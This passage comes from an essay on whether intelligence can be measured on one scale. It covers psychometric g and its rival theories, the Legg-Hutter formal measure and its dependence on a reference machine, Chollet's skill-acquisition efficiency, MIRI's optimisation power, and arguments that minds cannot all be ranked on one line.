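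The history refutes the claim that test designers simply created the positive manifold. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* also describes a study of twins raised apart that gave participants 42 tests from three separate batteries. All 861 correlations were positive, even between tests whose designers had worked independently.

Wendy Johnson and colleagues extracted a *g* factor from each of the three batteries and could not distinguish the factors statistically. This result is consistent with Thomson's model, provided that each battery samples widely from a common pool of abilities. In the ten-test example above, tests in a second set of ten drawn from the same 1,000 abilities would correlate with those in the first at 0.5, as tests within a set do, so a factor analysis would find the same *g* in both sets. The blogger takes the result as evidence against Thomson, arguing that different tests would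 sample different abilities and so produce different factors. The result does count against Shalizi's claim that factors from different batteries would agree only by luck.

### Jensen's case for something real

The blogger also quotes other objections to Thomson from Jensen's 1998 book. Repeating a string of digits forwards and repeating it backwards must use many of the same small abilities, yet they correlate with each other less than vocabulary correlates with arranging patterned blocks. Raven's matrices, a test in which people complete patterns of shapes, requires hardly any knowledge but has one of the highest loadings on *g*. Brain damage sometimes destroys one ability while sparing another that normally correlates with it closely. If the two abilities were largely made of the same elements, the damage should impair both.

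Jensen's alternative analogy was two electric motors running on one battery. The motors share no parts, but both slow as the battery runs down, and either can break without harming the other. The battery is much like Spearman's mental energy. The analogy accounts well for the effects of brain damage, but not for why Raven's matrices should drain the battery more than repeating digits does.

Jensen also looked for *g* outside the tests. In an experiment he cites in the Novartis Foundation volume, E. W. P. Schafer played 50 clicks to each of 50 young adults and recorded their brains' electrical responses. The response shrinks as a person gets used to the sound, and it shrank more in people with higher IQs, with a correlation of 0.59. Jensen then compared the 11 parts of the IQ test and found that those with higher loadings on *g* tended to correlate more closely with the shrinking. Vocabulary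 had a loading of 0.77 and a correlation of 0.45, while repeating digits had a loading of 0.32 and a correlation of 0.03.

This match with brain recordings is some evidence that *g* is not a mere artefact of arithmetic, although 50 people is a small sample. But Thomson's model can produce the same pattern. If some feature of the brain slightly improves all the small abilities, a test that draws on more of the common abilities will have a higher loading on *g* and also correlate more closely with that feature.

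The evidence on brain size is also hard to interpret. Jensen put the correlation between brain size and IQ at about 0.4. But he also described a study of about 80 very short people in Ecuador whose heads were no bigger than a three-year-old's and whose IQ scores were normal.

Jensen was more cautious about *g* than many of his readers. He wrote that it is something in the brain that makes abilities correlate, and not really an ability itself. When the biologist John Maynard Smith asked at the symposium whether he was looking for one thing, Jensen replied that it was "just a component of variance, not necessarily one brain process". Even so, he was betting that a few features of the brain would share a general factor, and that this factor would coincide with *g*.

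Many psychologists care less about what causes *g* than about what it predicts. The Human Varieties post cites a large study by Ian Deary and colleagues, who measured *g* in English children at 11 and compared it with their school examination results about five years later. The early scores accounted for about 59 per cent of the differences in mathematics and 18 per cent in art and design. For the blogger, *g* would therefore matter even if Thomson were right, just as people differ in height even though height is only the combined length of several bones.

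Shalizi anticipated this argument. He imagined combining IQ, physical fitness and good looks into one score, which he guessed would predict success in life even better than IQ does. Nobody would conclude that all three had a single cause. The predictive power of *g* supports a version of the scalar reading, in which *g* summarises human abilities as height summarises bone lengths, but the causal reading needs other evidence.

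### Abilities that help each other

In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed the *mutualism* model, which produces a positive manifold without a common cause or a common pool of small abilities. In this model, abilities start out separate and help each other to grow. For example, a large vocabulary makes it easier to follow a lesson in reasoning, and someone who reasons well can work out what new words mean.

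A version with two abilities shows how this produces correlations. Suppose each ability's final level is its own limit plus a fraction *m* of the other's final level. If the two limits are unrelated and equally variable across people, the final levels correlate at 2*m* / (1 + *m*²), or 0.47 when *m* is a quarter. With many abilities the links can be weaker, and *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* points out that they need not connect every pair or work equally in both directions.

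*Process overlap theory*, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, is closer to Thomson's model. A test question requires some processes specific to its subject and some executive processes, such as holding information in mind and ignoring distractions. Very different tests require the same executive processes, so their scores correlate. Unlike Thomson's abilities, these processes cannot fully make up for one another. A person who can't keep the question in mind will get it wrong, however large their vocabulary. The theory would explain why Raven's matrices has such a high loading, since the test relies heavily on executive processes and little on knowledge. In this theory, *g* summarises the results of the processes but does not cause anything.

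These theories are hard to tell apart with one round of tests, because quite different causes can produce the same correlations. But mutualism predicts that a child who gains in one ability will later gain in others. Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 160 Chinese schoolchildren three times and concluded that associative learning and fluid intelligence strengthened each other.

Sorjonen, Melin and Melin dispute this in *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence* (2026). They could not get the original data, so they simulated data with the same correlations, which is enough to reproduce this kind of analysis. Using the original type of model, they again found signs that learning improved later intelligence, but the reverse effect was no longer statistically significant. They then ran the model backwards in time, where a genuine effect should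 change sign, but the effect of learning stayed positive. Another standard model showed no effect in either direction, and a model with no direct influence between the two abilities fitted the data very well. They had earlier raised similar doubts about a well-known study of vocabulary and reasoning by Rogier Kievit and colleagues (2017). Their criticisms remove some of the best evidence for mutualism but do not refute it.

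Training studies test more directly whether abilities help each other to grow, because researchers can improve one ability and watch the others. A 2013 review of working memory training by Monica Melby-Lervåg and Charles Hulme, which the Human Varieties post cites, found short-term gains in the trained skill and none in other abilities. In *Beyond Structure and Change* (2026), Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues gave 30 sessions of attention training to 155 children aged about five to seven. In 64 analyses, they found no reliable transfer to untrained abilities. The study had no untrained comparison group, and its measures of some abilities were unreliable, so it could have missed small effects. Still, if abilities help each other to grow, they seem to do so slowly.

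### Differences within one person

If *g* were like a battery whose charge varies from day to day, a person's scores on all kinds of test should rise and fall together. Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, using data from 101 adults in their twenties and early thirties who had each done nine tasks on about 100 days. The tasks covered speed, episodic memory and working memory. In one, people kept four digits in mind while adding to them and subtracting from them.

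The general factor was much less prominent when one person's scores were compared across days than when different people were compared. The pattern of correlations also varied from person to person. In both comparisons, working memory contributed most to what the tasks had in common, which fits process overlap theory fairly well. The results fit poorly with the idea that the common cause is a fluctuating supply of energy, but a cause that hardly changes from day to day, such as genes or schooling, could still explain the differences between people.

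Demetriou and colleagues also found a similar result when they followed the growth of 313 children in Cyprus, who had taken tests three times at yearly intervals. Children who ranked high on the general factor compared with other children tended to stay high, with a correlation of 0.71 over two years. But general improvement in the first year was almost unrelated to general improvement in the second, with a correlation of only 0.02, so there was no sign of a lasting general rate of growth.

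### Why g is not a scale for minds

Every number in a factor analysis of human tests comes from comparing people. If everyone in a town had the same abilities, their scores would not vary and there would be no *g* to extract, however high or low those abilities were. An engineer can measure a single engine's power on Prony's brake without knowing about any other engine, but there is no comparable way to measure one person's *g*. Shalizi explains that, on Spearman's own theory, even tests without error would not determine a person's *g*, because ten tests give ten equations with eleven unknowns (the ten specific factors and *g*).

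In the Novartis Foundation volume, Jensen made a related distinction between intelligence and *g*. He used "intelligence" for the structures that let all healthy human brains learn, remember, speak and reason. The *g* factor concerns differences between people in how well those structures work. A theory of *g* might therefore explain why one person reasons better than another without explaining how people reason.

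The size of the general factor also changes with the population, as Guilford's students showed. Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues (2024), in *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*, found that scores in Austria rose between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations between tests weakened, so the general factor shrank. This makes sense if *g* is understood as a pattern of differences, because everyone can improve while their strengths become more varied. If *g* were an amount of mental power, the result would be like a fleet of cars getting faster while its horsepower fell.

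Loadings calculated from human test scores don't apply to minds that are not human. A person who is very good at arithmetic probably has a better vocabulary than average, and correlations like this let researchers use a few tests as a sample of everything a person can do. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than anyone alive but has no vocabulary. Scoring it with human loadings would credit it with abilities that usually accompany arithmetic in people but that it lacks. Researchers can run a new factor analysis on a population of machines, as some have done with language models, but its general factor would describe how those machines differ from one another. Placing a machine and a person on the same scale would require further evidence.

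## Formal measures of intelligence for any agent

Scores that come from comparing people with one another can't measure a machine's intelligence, so some researchers define intelligence mathematically for any agent, including people. The best-known attempt is *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, by the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2006). They gathered psychologists' definitions and found that most described someone who pursues aims in surroundings they don't fully know. They summarized these definitions by saying that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

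### Deriving the formula

In Legg and Hutter's set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent replies with an action. An agent, written π, is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history of the exchange. An environment, written μ, is a rule that gives the next observation and reward. Either rule can involve chance. They used rewards because an agent such as a dog can't follow a description of a goal but can learn which tricks earn a treat. This makes the goal part of the environment, so chess that rewards winning is a different environment from chess that rewards losing.

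The agent's success in an environment, V(π, μ), is the total reward it can expect. To compare agents this way, we must choose how to weigh early rewards against late ones. Suppose that only action 1 earns a reward. One agent acts at random. Another chooses action 0 for 100 rounds, action 1 until round 5,000, and then acts at random. The first agent is ahead after 100 rounds and behind after 5,000, and in the very long run their average rewards are equal. Researchers usually discount later rewards at some rate, but each rate gives a different measure. Legg and Hutter wanted one test, so they admitted only environments whose total reward can't exceed 1. Each environment then sets the balance between early and late rewards, just as it sets the goal.

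Legg and Hutter took the "wide range" of environments to be every environment that a computer program could simulate. There are infinitely many, and equal weights would add up to infinity, so the weights have to differ, and they gave simpler environments more. The complexity of an environment, K(μ), is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on some fixed general-purpose computer, the *reference machine*. The environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit halves it. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million.

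They favour simplicity because intelligence tests already do. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and then 58. The examiner marks 58 wrong only because its rule is more complicated.

Putting the pieces together gives the agent's intelligence, written with the Greek letter upsilon:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

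An agent's score is the sum of its expected rewards in all the environments, each multiplied by that environment's weight. No program the reference machine accepts is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1. Each expected reward is also at most 1, so every agent gets a single number between 0 and 1, however many environments there are.

Some of the resulting scores look sensible. An agent that acts at random scores low. An agent that records which actions have brought the most reward, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher, because almost every environment has some regularity that such an agent can exploit. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complicated environment among infinitely many.

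Nobody can calculate a real agent's score exactly. Finding K(μ) requires ruling out every shorter program, and no general method can tell which of those programs will eventually stop. Legg and Hutter suggested replacing K with a measure of complexity that also counts a program's running time, which a computer can calculate. José Hernández-Orallo's earlier C-Test had used such a measure to generate sequence puzzles that people then solved. But replacing K changes the weights, which can change the ranking of agents.

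### Changing the reference machine

Suppose that only two environments have any noticeable weight and that two agents do well in different ones.

| | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Score with weights 1/2 and 1/4 | Score with weights 1/4 and 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.325 |
| Agent B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

With the first set of weights, A scores 0.9/2 + 0.2/4 = 0.50 and B scores 0.4/2 + 0.8/4 = 0.40. Swapping the weights puts B ahead, although neither agent has changed. This rank reversal is possible because the agents' profiles cross.

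Changing the reference machine can swap weights in this way. A reference machine is like a programming language. In a language with a built-in command for mazes, a maze takes a short program and gets a large weight. Replacing that command with one for card games lowers the weight of mazes and raises the weight of card games. There is no mathematically correct choice of language, and some philosophers argue that every weighting is arbitrary.

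Any general-purpose computer can run another's programs using an interpreter, a program of fixed length. If the longer of the two machines' interpreters has c bits, their values of K differ by at most c, and their weights differ by at most a factor of 2^c. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a change of machine could still change the relative intelligence of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly capable agents, provided the machines are simple. However, even a 100-bit interpreter allows the weights to differ by a factor of about 10^30.

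A fixed difference of this kind does little harm in pure prediction. A predictor that weights hypotheses by 2^(−K) makes a limited number of mistakes on any computable sequence, and using a different machine raises that limit by a fixed amount, however long the sequence is. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the harm is not limited in this way for agents that act.

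Leike and Hutter examined AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter had devised earlier. AIXI first gives every computable environment a probability based on its simplicity, updates these probabilities as it observes more, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. No agent scores higher on Υ, as long as AIXI and the test use the same reference machine. Leike and Hutter then built reference machines that make AIXI behave absurdly. In one construction, they choose any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and make AIXI assign a high probability to receiving zero reward for ever once it departs from that policy. AIXI then follows the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. Because it never departs, it never learns that departing would not have this effect. If the chosen policy predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI will get a third of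 the bits right, which is worse than tossing a coin.

An AIXI built on a machine like this can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when judged on an ordinary machine. The test can also be rigged, because for any computable policy, even doing nothing, some reference machine gives it nearly the highest possible score. For example, a machine could give 99.9 per cent of the weight to an environment where the first action leads to a reward of either 1 forever or 0 forever. Every agent that happens to start with the right action would then score above 0.999, and every other agent would score below 0.001, whatever else they can do.

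Leike and Hutter call the machines in these proofs unnatural, and a defender of Υ could reasonably ask for a natural one. They report that Markus Müller tried in 2010 to find natural machines by looking at how easily machines simulate one another, and proved that his method gives no answer. If the reference machine were required to have short interpreters to and from a standard machine, someone would still have to choose the standard machine, and the rule might not exclude the bad machines. For example, one bad machine makes AIXI follow an imposed policy until its expected reward falls to 0.001. This machine needs only ten extra bits to run the standard machine's programs, and if the policy is simple, the interpreter in the other direction can be short too.

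These results show that the choice of reference machine can change the order of the agents, which the choice of size for a unit such as horsepower can't do. They don't show how often switching from one ordinary machine to another would change the order of two real agents.

Υ is also hard to read as a ratio scale. One convention that Leike and Hutter mention balances the environments so that an agent acting at random scores exactly 1/2. Every agent scores below 1, because some environments give no reward regardless of what the agent does, so under this convention no agent could be twice as intelligent as one acting at random.

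### Dominance and the no-free-lunch theorem

Comparing agents by dominance requires no weights, but Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments.

To prove this, suppose that two agents behave identically up to some point and then choose different actions. Some computable environment leads them both to that point, then gives a reward of 1 for ever to any agent that chooses as the first does and 0 for ever to all others. Another does the opposite. Each agent therefore outscores the other in some environment, even if one is AIXI and the other does nothing. Good's and Bostrom's definitions of superintelligence avoid this result because they cover only human activities or domains of interest, and few people are interested in an environment designed to punish one particular choice.

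By the *no-free-lunch theorem*, as Chollet (2019) summarises it in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, any two optimisation algorithms perform equally well on average across all possible problems. Suppose, for example, that two agents have seen the bits 01010101 and must predict the next one. One expects the pattern to continue and predicts 0, while the other predicts 1. Of the two nine-bit strings that begin this way, one ends in 0 and the other in 1, so if all strings are equally likely, each agent has an even chance of being right. The same is true after any other beginning.

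The theorem assumes that every problem is equally likely, so it doesn't show that general intelligence is impossible, as people sometimes think. In the example, this assumption amounts to a world where a fair coin decides each bit, so experience is useless. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of any given length have a program more than ten bits shorter than themselves, so weighting all strings equally gives almost all the weight to noise. The real world has stable laws, and its past is a good guide to its future. As Chollet points out, the tasks that matter in our universe don't fit the theorem's assumption. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a mind that is better than any human at practically everything humans care about. It also doesn't apply to Υ, whose weights of 2^(−K) favour worlds with simple patterns.

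The theorem does establish that a learner has to assume something about its problems to do better than chance. Anyone who measures general ability has to make a similar assumption when weighting the tasks.

### Skill per unit of experience

Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, accepts this and asks for a stated range of tasks, which he calls a *scope*. He also thinks skill is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can give a program skill at a task by building in knowledge or supplying huge amounts of training data. A program that only looks up the most similar situation it has seen could master any video game, given enough examples. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

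He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. Each task in the scope contributes roughly

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks. *Skill* is a fixed standard that the system has to reach, and systems that reach it only some of the time lose part of the score. *Value* is how much the person making the comparison cares about the task. The other three terms are measured against the length of the shortest program that solves the task. *Prior knowledge* is the share of that program's information that the system already has before training. *Experience* is the relevant new information it receives during training, as a fraction of the same length. *Generalisation difficulty* is the share that neither the system's initial state nor the simplest perfect solution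 to the training examples provides.

Suppose two systems reach the same standard on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.4, and each begins with prior knowledge of 0.2. The first needs experience of 0.2, so its ratio is 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.2) = 1. The second needs 0.6, so its ratio is 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.5. On this task, the first system is twice as intelligent as the second, which means it reached the same skill with half as much information.

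Chollet's measure is closer to a car's fuel economy than to its horsepower. He describes intelligence as a kind of conversion rate, from information to the ability to handle new situations. A system that can already do a task before training scores badly on this measure, because it has nothing left to generalise. A machine that needed enormous amounts of data to outperform humanity at everything would meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence but could still score low on Chollet's measure.

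To explain what "general" means here, Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. Researchers who tested people on tasks such as sprinting, swimming and sit-ups would expect the results to correlate, so they would find a general factor of fitness. That would not mean a fit person could cope with any physical task. Human bodies evolved on the savanna and can also climb Everest, but they are useless on the surface of Venus and in nearly all the rest of the universe.

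In "On the Measure of Intelligence", François Chollet argues that human minds, like human bodies, are specialized. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a computer following the simple rule of going to the farthest remaining point each time. They pack shapes well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four. Chollet concludes that it is a mistake to try to measure all intelligence on "a single absolute scale", as Legg and Hutter do, and that tests for machines should use human tasks as their frame of reference.

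The comparison with fitness is a good argument for naming the scope, but the difficulty with weights remains. Chollet's formula assigns a value to each task, and he considers it entirely subjective whether one scope is more valuable than another. If each of two systems learns some tasks faster than the other, changing the values can still reverse their ranking. His formula also relies on shortest programs, so nobody can compute it exactly either. As a practical substitute, he created ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles that require little knowledge and provide only a few examples each.

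### Optimisation power

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thinks of intelligence as an agent's power to steer the future towards outcomes it prefers. MIRI calls this *optimisation power* and treats it as the same idea as Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition. To measure it in bits, Yudkowsky has proposed ranking all possible outcomes in the agent's order of preference and finding what share of them are at least as good as the one it achieves. Each halving of that share counts as one bit, so an agent that gets the best of 1,024 outcomes has exerted 10 bits of optimisation power.

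The number of bits depends on how someone divides the outcomes. A win at chess is one of three results, so it is worth about 1.6 bits. The same win gets a different figure if each possible final position is a separate outcome. The measure also describes one achievement by an agent with one set of preferences. To turn it into a general score, MIRI suggests averaging over a standard set of preferences and environments that matter to people. Unlike Υ, this average would depend openly on human interests. An AI's ability to do science would count for more than its ability to paint abstract pictures, and success in our solar system for more than success inside a black hole.

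MIRI adds that if two agents achieve equally good outcomes, the one that uses far fewer resources seems more intelligent. Its working definition therefore divides optimisation power by the resources used, which Yudkowsky called "efficient cross-domain optimization". This division can reverse a ranking. Suppose one agent exerts 10 bits of optimisation power with 5 units of energy and another exerts 8 bits with 2 units. The first has more optimisation power, but the second has more per unit of energy, at 4 bits compared with 2. Dividing by time instead of energy could reverse the order again.

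Chollet faces the same choice. His main formula counts only information, but he lists computation, time, energy and risk as other things that a measure of efficiency might include. For superintelligence, total ability seems more relevant than ability per unit of resources, because a machine that could outwit everyone would be no less able to do so if it used the output of a power station.

### Prediction and steering

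*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, divides the work of intelligence into prediction, which is anticipating what will happen, and steering, which is acting to bring about a chosen result. The book's online supplement compares minds to engines in terms of the work they do, and argues that only prediction can be scored objectively.

The argument depends on how forecasts are scored. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the sky is blue. If the score is the probability given to what happens, an honest forecast scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, while claiming 100 per cent certainty scores 0.8, so the rule rewards bluffing. Using the logarithm of the probability fixes this, because honest probabilities then get the best average score, and a forecaster who gave no chance to something that happens scores minus infinity. Several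 rules reward honesty, but according to If Anyone Builds It, the logarithm is the only one that also gives the same total whether "blue and dry" counts as one question or two.

This impressive result settles more than Legg and Hutter could settle for rewards, but it doesn't determine which questions to ask, and that choice can change which forecaster ranks higher. Suppose one forecaster gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on every weather question and 0.5 on every election question, while another gives 0.6 and 0.7. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities ranks the forecasters in the same order as multiplying the probabilities. With one question of each kind, the first forecaster is ahead, with a product of 0.45 to the second's 0.42. With one weather question and two election questions, the second is ahead, by 0.294 to 0.225.

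The supplement gives a partial answer. Two minds with the same information are predicting the same world, so their predictions will converge as they get better. Disagreements over which questions to include would then matter less and less among very good predictors, though they would still matter for minds that are far from the limit or that know different things.

Unlike prediction, steering can't be judged without knowing what the agent wants. Two equally skilled generals on opposite sides of a war are trying to bring about opposite results. If Alice likes pepperoni pizza and Bob likes pineapple, a pineapple pizza is a failure for her and a success for him. *If Anyone Builds It* supports the division between prediction and steering with the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. Roughly, the theorem implies that an agent either wastes opportunities or acts as if it had a set of probabilities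 and a *utility function*, which states how much it values each outcome. The probabilities can be accurate or inaccurate, but the utility function can take any form.

Steering skill is meaningful even when the destination can be freely chosen. The supplement acknowledges that an instructor can teach someone to drive wherever they later want to go. A tester could therefore give two agents the same goal, see which does better, and repeat this with many goals. Υ works this way, since every goal that a program can describe is part of some environment. The tester still has to decide how much weight to give each goal.

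Prediction and steering are also hard to separate in practice. To predict how an unfamiliar material behaves, a scientist may have to plan an experiment, obtain equipment and revise the plan halfway through, all of which is steering. A mind's scores for the two would then depend on each other.

### From AGI to superintelligence on one continuum

The most prominent recent use of Υ is in a Google DeepMind report whose authors include both inventors of the measure. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) discusses how AI might develop from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to artificial superintelligence (ASI). It defines AGI as a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and ASI as one that outperforms large groups of human experts in virtually every domain of human interest.

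Under the second standard that Genewein and colleagues set, an ASI should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it should finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. Bostrom compared a superintelligence with individual human brains, but Genewein and colleagues compare it with something like a whole research field, and they allow it to consist of millions of copies of an AI working together.

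They place AGI and ASI on a continuum of Legg-Hutter scores that ends at AIXI. Because the score is continuous, they see no need to say exactly where AGI stops and ASI starts, as long as the two are far apart. They say their use of the score is "not literal", and they don't calculate it for any system. The score gives the scale a direction and an upper end, while comparisons with people define the two points that matter for the report, AGI and ASI.

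Genewein and colleagues acknowledge several difficulties with Υ. They expect real systems to have uneven abilities, so that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks. They note that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice, though theorists often treat it as irrelevant in the limit. They offer tasks of current and future human interest as an alternative for those who find "all computable tasks" too broad. Excluding all other tasks would invalidate many proofs about AIXI, so they suggest that it might be better to give those tasks less weight.

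This seems a fair use of the measure as an illustration, but it can mislead. A continuous score has values between AGI and ASI, but real systems may not pass through them gradually, and two systems with the same score may not be able to do the same things. The definition of ASI works just as well without the score, because it requires a system to exceed expert groups in virtually every domain, which means comparing their abilities domain by domain.

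### Which readings the measures support

Υ, optimisation power, and the account of prediction and steering all fit the functional reading, since each depends only on what an agent does. Chollet's measure doesn't fit it, because two systems can give identical answers on every test and still differ in intelligence by that measure if one of them saw more examples first. To score them, an examiner has to know what each system contained before training and what it learned from.

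Υ comes closest to defining intelligence by a single quantity, because it ranks every possible agent once someone has chosen a reference machine. The ranking depends on that choice, just as a decathlon ranking depends on the points table a committee wrote. Chollet's formula ranks systems within one scope and one set of values. To rank agents by optimisation power, someone must choose a standard set of goals and make a decision about resources. The logarithmic rule ranks predictors on a given list of questions, and If Anyone Builds It offers no single number that combines prediction with steering.

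The causal reading gets much less support. Leike and Hutter point out that if later rewards count for little, an agent can score almost as high as AIXI on Υ by memorising what AIXI would do in a limited number of early turns. The agent would be a lookup table, with no learning or reasoning. It would be too large to build, since a table for 20 turns with ten possible inputs per turn needs more than 10^19 entries. But its score shows that a high Υ doesn't depend on any particular ingredient.

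A supporter of the causal reading could answer that only agents of a feasible size matter, and that these must get their high scores by some general method. AIXI has such a method, since it uses the same procedure for prediction and planning in every environment. Genewein and colleagues add that some programs approximate AIXI and are certain to improve with more computing power, which suggests that computing power is what is missing. They also report, however, that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains in the score, and that researchers have not yet turned the theory into practical algorithms that scale.

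Learning efficiency, which Chollet's formula measures, is a more plausible ingredient, since a mind that learns efficiently could become good at many things. But the formula averages this efficiency over tasks, and that average can be calculated whether or not a system that learns one task quickly also learns the others quickly.

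## Can all minds be ranked on one line?

Legg and Hutter's formula ranks every possible agent, but only after someone has chosen the machine that sets the weights. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) that no such choice is the right one. They reject what they call the *linear model*, the view that all intelligent beings have a place, at least roughly, on one scale from less to more intelligent. A chess program ranks below a person on that scale even though it plays better chess, because it can't do anything else.

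### Too many tasks and no agreed weights

Their argument comes down to four premises:

1. Intelligence is the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information.
2. There are a great many kinds of goal and environment, and a mind can be good with some kinds and bad with others.
3. Nobody has a definitive way to divide goals and environments into kinds, or to decide how much each kind should count.
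4. Combining a mind's results into one number requires both the division and the weights.

If these claims are true, any number that orders all minds is partly arbitrary. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine a Model X that gives some mind an intelligence of 3.56. They think there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible but gives a very different result.

People's abilities are as uneven as those of machines. People can't detect electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and nearly all their plans would fail in the deep sea or inside the Earth's crust. It would be unfair to judge their intelligence by these limits, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it would be just as unfair to conclude that a self-driving car lacks general intelligence because it can't play chess.

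The way someone divides up the tasks can affect the ranking as much as the weights do. Suppose again that A scores 9 in arithmetic and 4 in board games, while B scores 6 and 7. If both tasks count equally, A and B tie at 13. Now a test designer splits board games into chess and Go, gives each mind its old board-game mark in both, and still counts every task equally. B leads A by 20 to 17. If the designer had split arithmetic into multiplication and division instead, A would have led by 22 to 19.

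C comes last on every list, with 6 points on the original and 9 on each of the longer ones. Models X and Y can give very different figures and still both rank C last. The four premises show only that no privileged number orders *all* minds, not that no two minds can be ordered.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow that the problem would be partly solved if a real, measurable general intelligence lay behind performance in many domains. Researchers could then try to measure it instead of arguing about how to weight the domains. They doubt that it exists, and they cite Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences, which has little evidence behind it. Their own example of vision supports the doubt better. Working out the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it is far from clear that this and solving verbal puzzles belong to a single ability. Leaving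 vision out would exclude a large part of what brains do and of what AI researchers have worked on.

The psychologist Steven Pinker has taken a similar position. Aaronson, a computer scientist, recalls that they disagreed mainly over whether "superintelligence" is a coherent concept, which Pinker firmly denied and Aaronson accepted with qualifications. Sarah Constantin replied that Pinker himself defends *g* as a sound statistical finding. The two views are consistent, because someone can accept *g* for people while denying that anything similar holds for every possible mind.

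### Savants and strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of another philosopher, Susan Schneider, who objects to the idea that AI must progress from narrow skills to human level and then to superintelligence. She describes *savant systems*, which far exceed people at some things and fall well short of them at others. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, had already used "savant" for software that greatly exceeds people in only one or a few domains, such as a pocket calculator or a program that predicts how proteins fold. Schneider's savants can be much broader. She has in mind chatbots, which handle a huge range of subjects but still have gaps that most adults don't.

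She uses *strict AGI* for a machine that behaves just like a normal human on ordinary cognitive tasks. Developers would have to make a chatbot worse at many things to turn it into one. Anyone who expects humanlike machines first, as a sign that superintelligence is coming, may therefore be surprised.

This warning would hold even if intelligence did form a line. A machine could pass the human level with a mix of strengths completely unlike a human's. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this to hikers passing the three-quarter mark on a mountain by different paths, though they think intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

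They prefer to ask how similar a mind is to ours. A *familiar intelligence* thinks as "we" do, and they recommend saying openly who "we" are. A *strange intelligence* has an unfamiliar pattern of abilities and failures. Familiarity is a matter of degree. A dog is more familiar than an octopus, and AI is the strangest intelligence people have met so far. A mind can also be familiar in what it does but strange in how it does it.

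Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image classifier mislabels it. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers making such mistakes were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. Critics have treated the mistakes as proof that the classifier never understood anything, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare them to optical illusions, which nobody regards as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

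They add that if intelligence were one-dimensional, a single absurd error, such as taking a strawberry for a toy poodle, would show that a system was nowhere near the human level. The linear model doesn't imply this. A decathlete can come last in the javelin and still win on total points, and a system could likewise make an absurd error and still rank near the human level on a single scale of intelligence.

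They are more convincing when they warn against the opposite mistake of inferring broad ability from a high score on one kind of test. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* quotes a passage in which Bostrom makes the same point. If we somehow learned that a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, he argues, we still wouldn't know whether it had as much general intelligence as an ordinary adult, because it might just be a bundle of programs for solving IQ questions.

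Chilson and Schwitzgebel also expect people to keep some areas of strength as long as machines and people are built differently, so they think uneven systems are much more likely than a machine that beats us at virtually everything. This forecast doesn't follow from intelligence having many dimensions. Rivals of similar overall ability have different strengths if they are built differently, but if one is far enough ahead, even its weakest ability can exceed the other's strongest.

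### Whether "smarter than humans" means anything

The technology writer Kevin Kelly drew a stronger conclusion in *The AI Cargo Cult* (*Wired*, April 2017), which also appeared on his blog as *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He wrote that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence is not a single dimension. He complained that people imagine intelligence as a scale like loudness, running from a small animal at the quiet end to a genius at the loud end, with plenty of room beyond.

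Kelly's best evidence comes from animals. Zoologists can't rank an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel by intelligence, as they should be able to if there were a single ladder. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but its mind is dim in other ways. Kelly expects artificial minds to be similarly uneven, with many exceeding us in some respects, and he would call them alien rather than superhuman.

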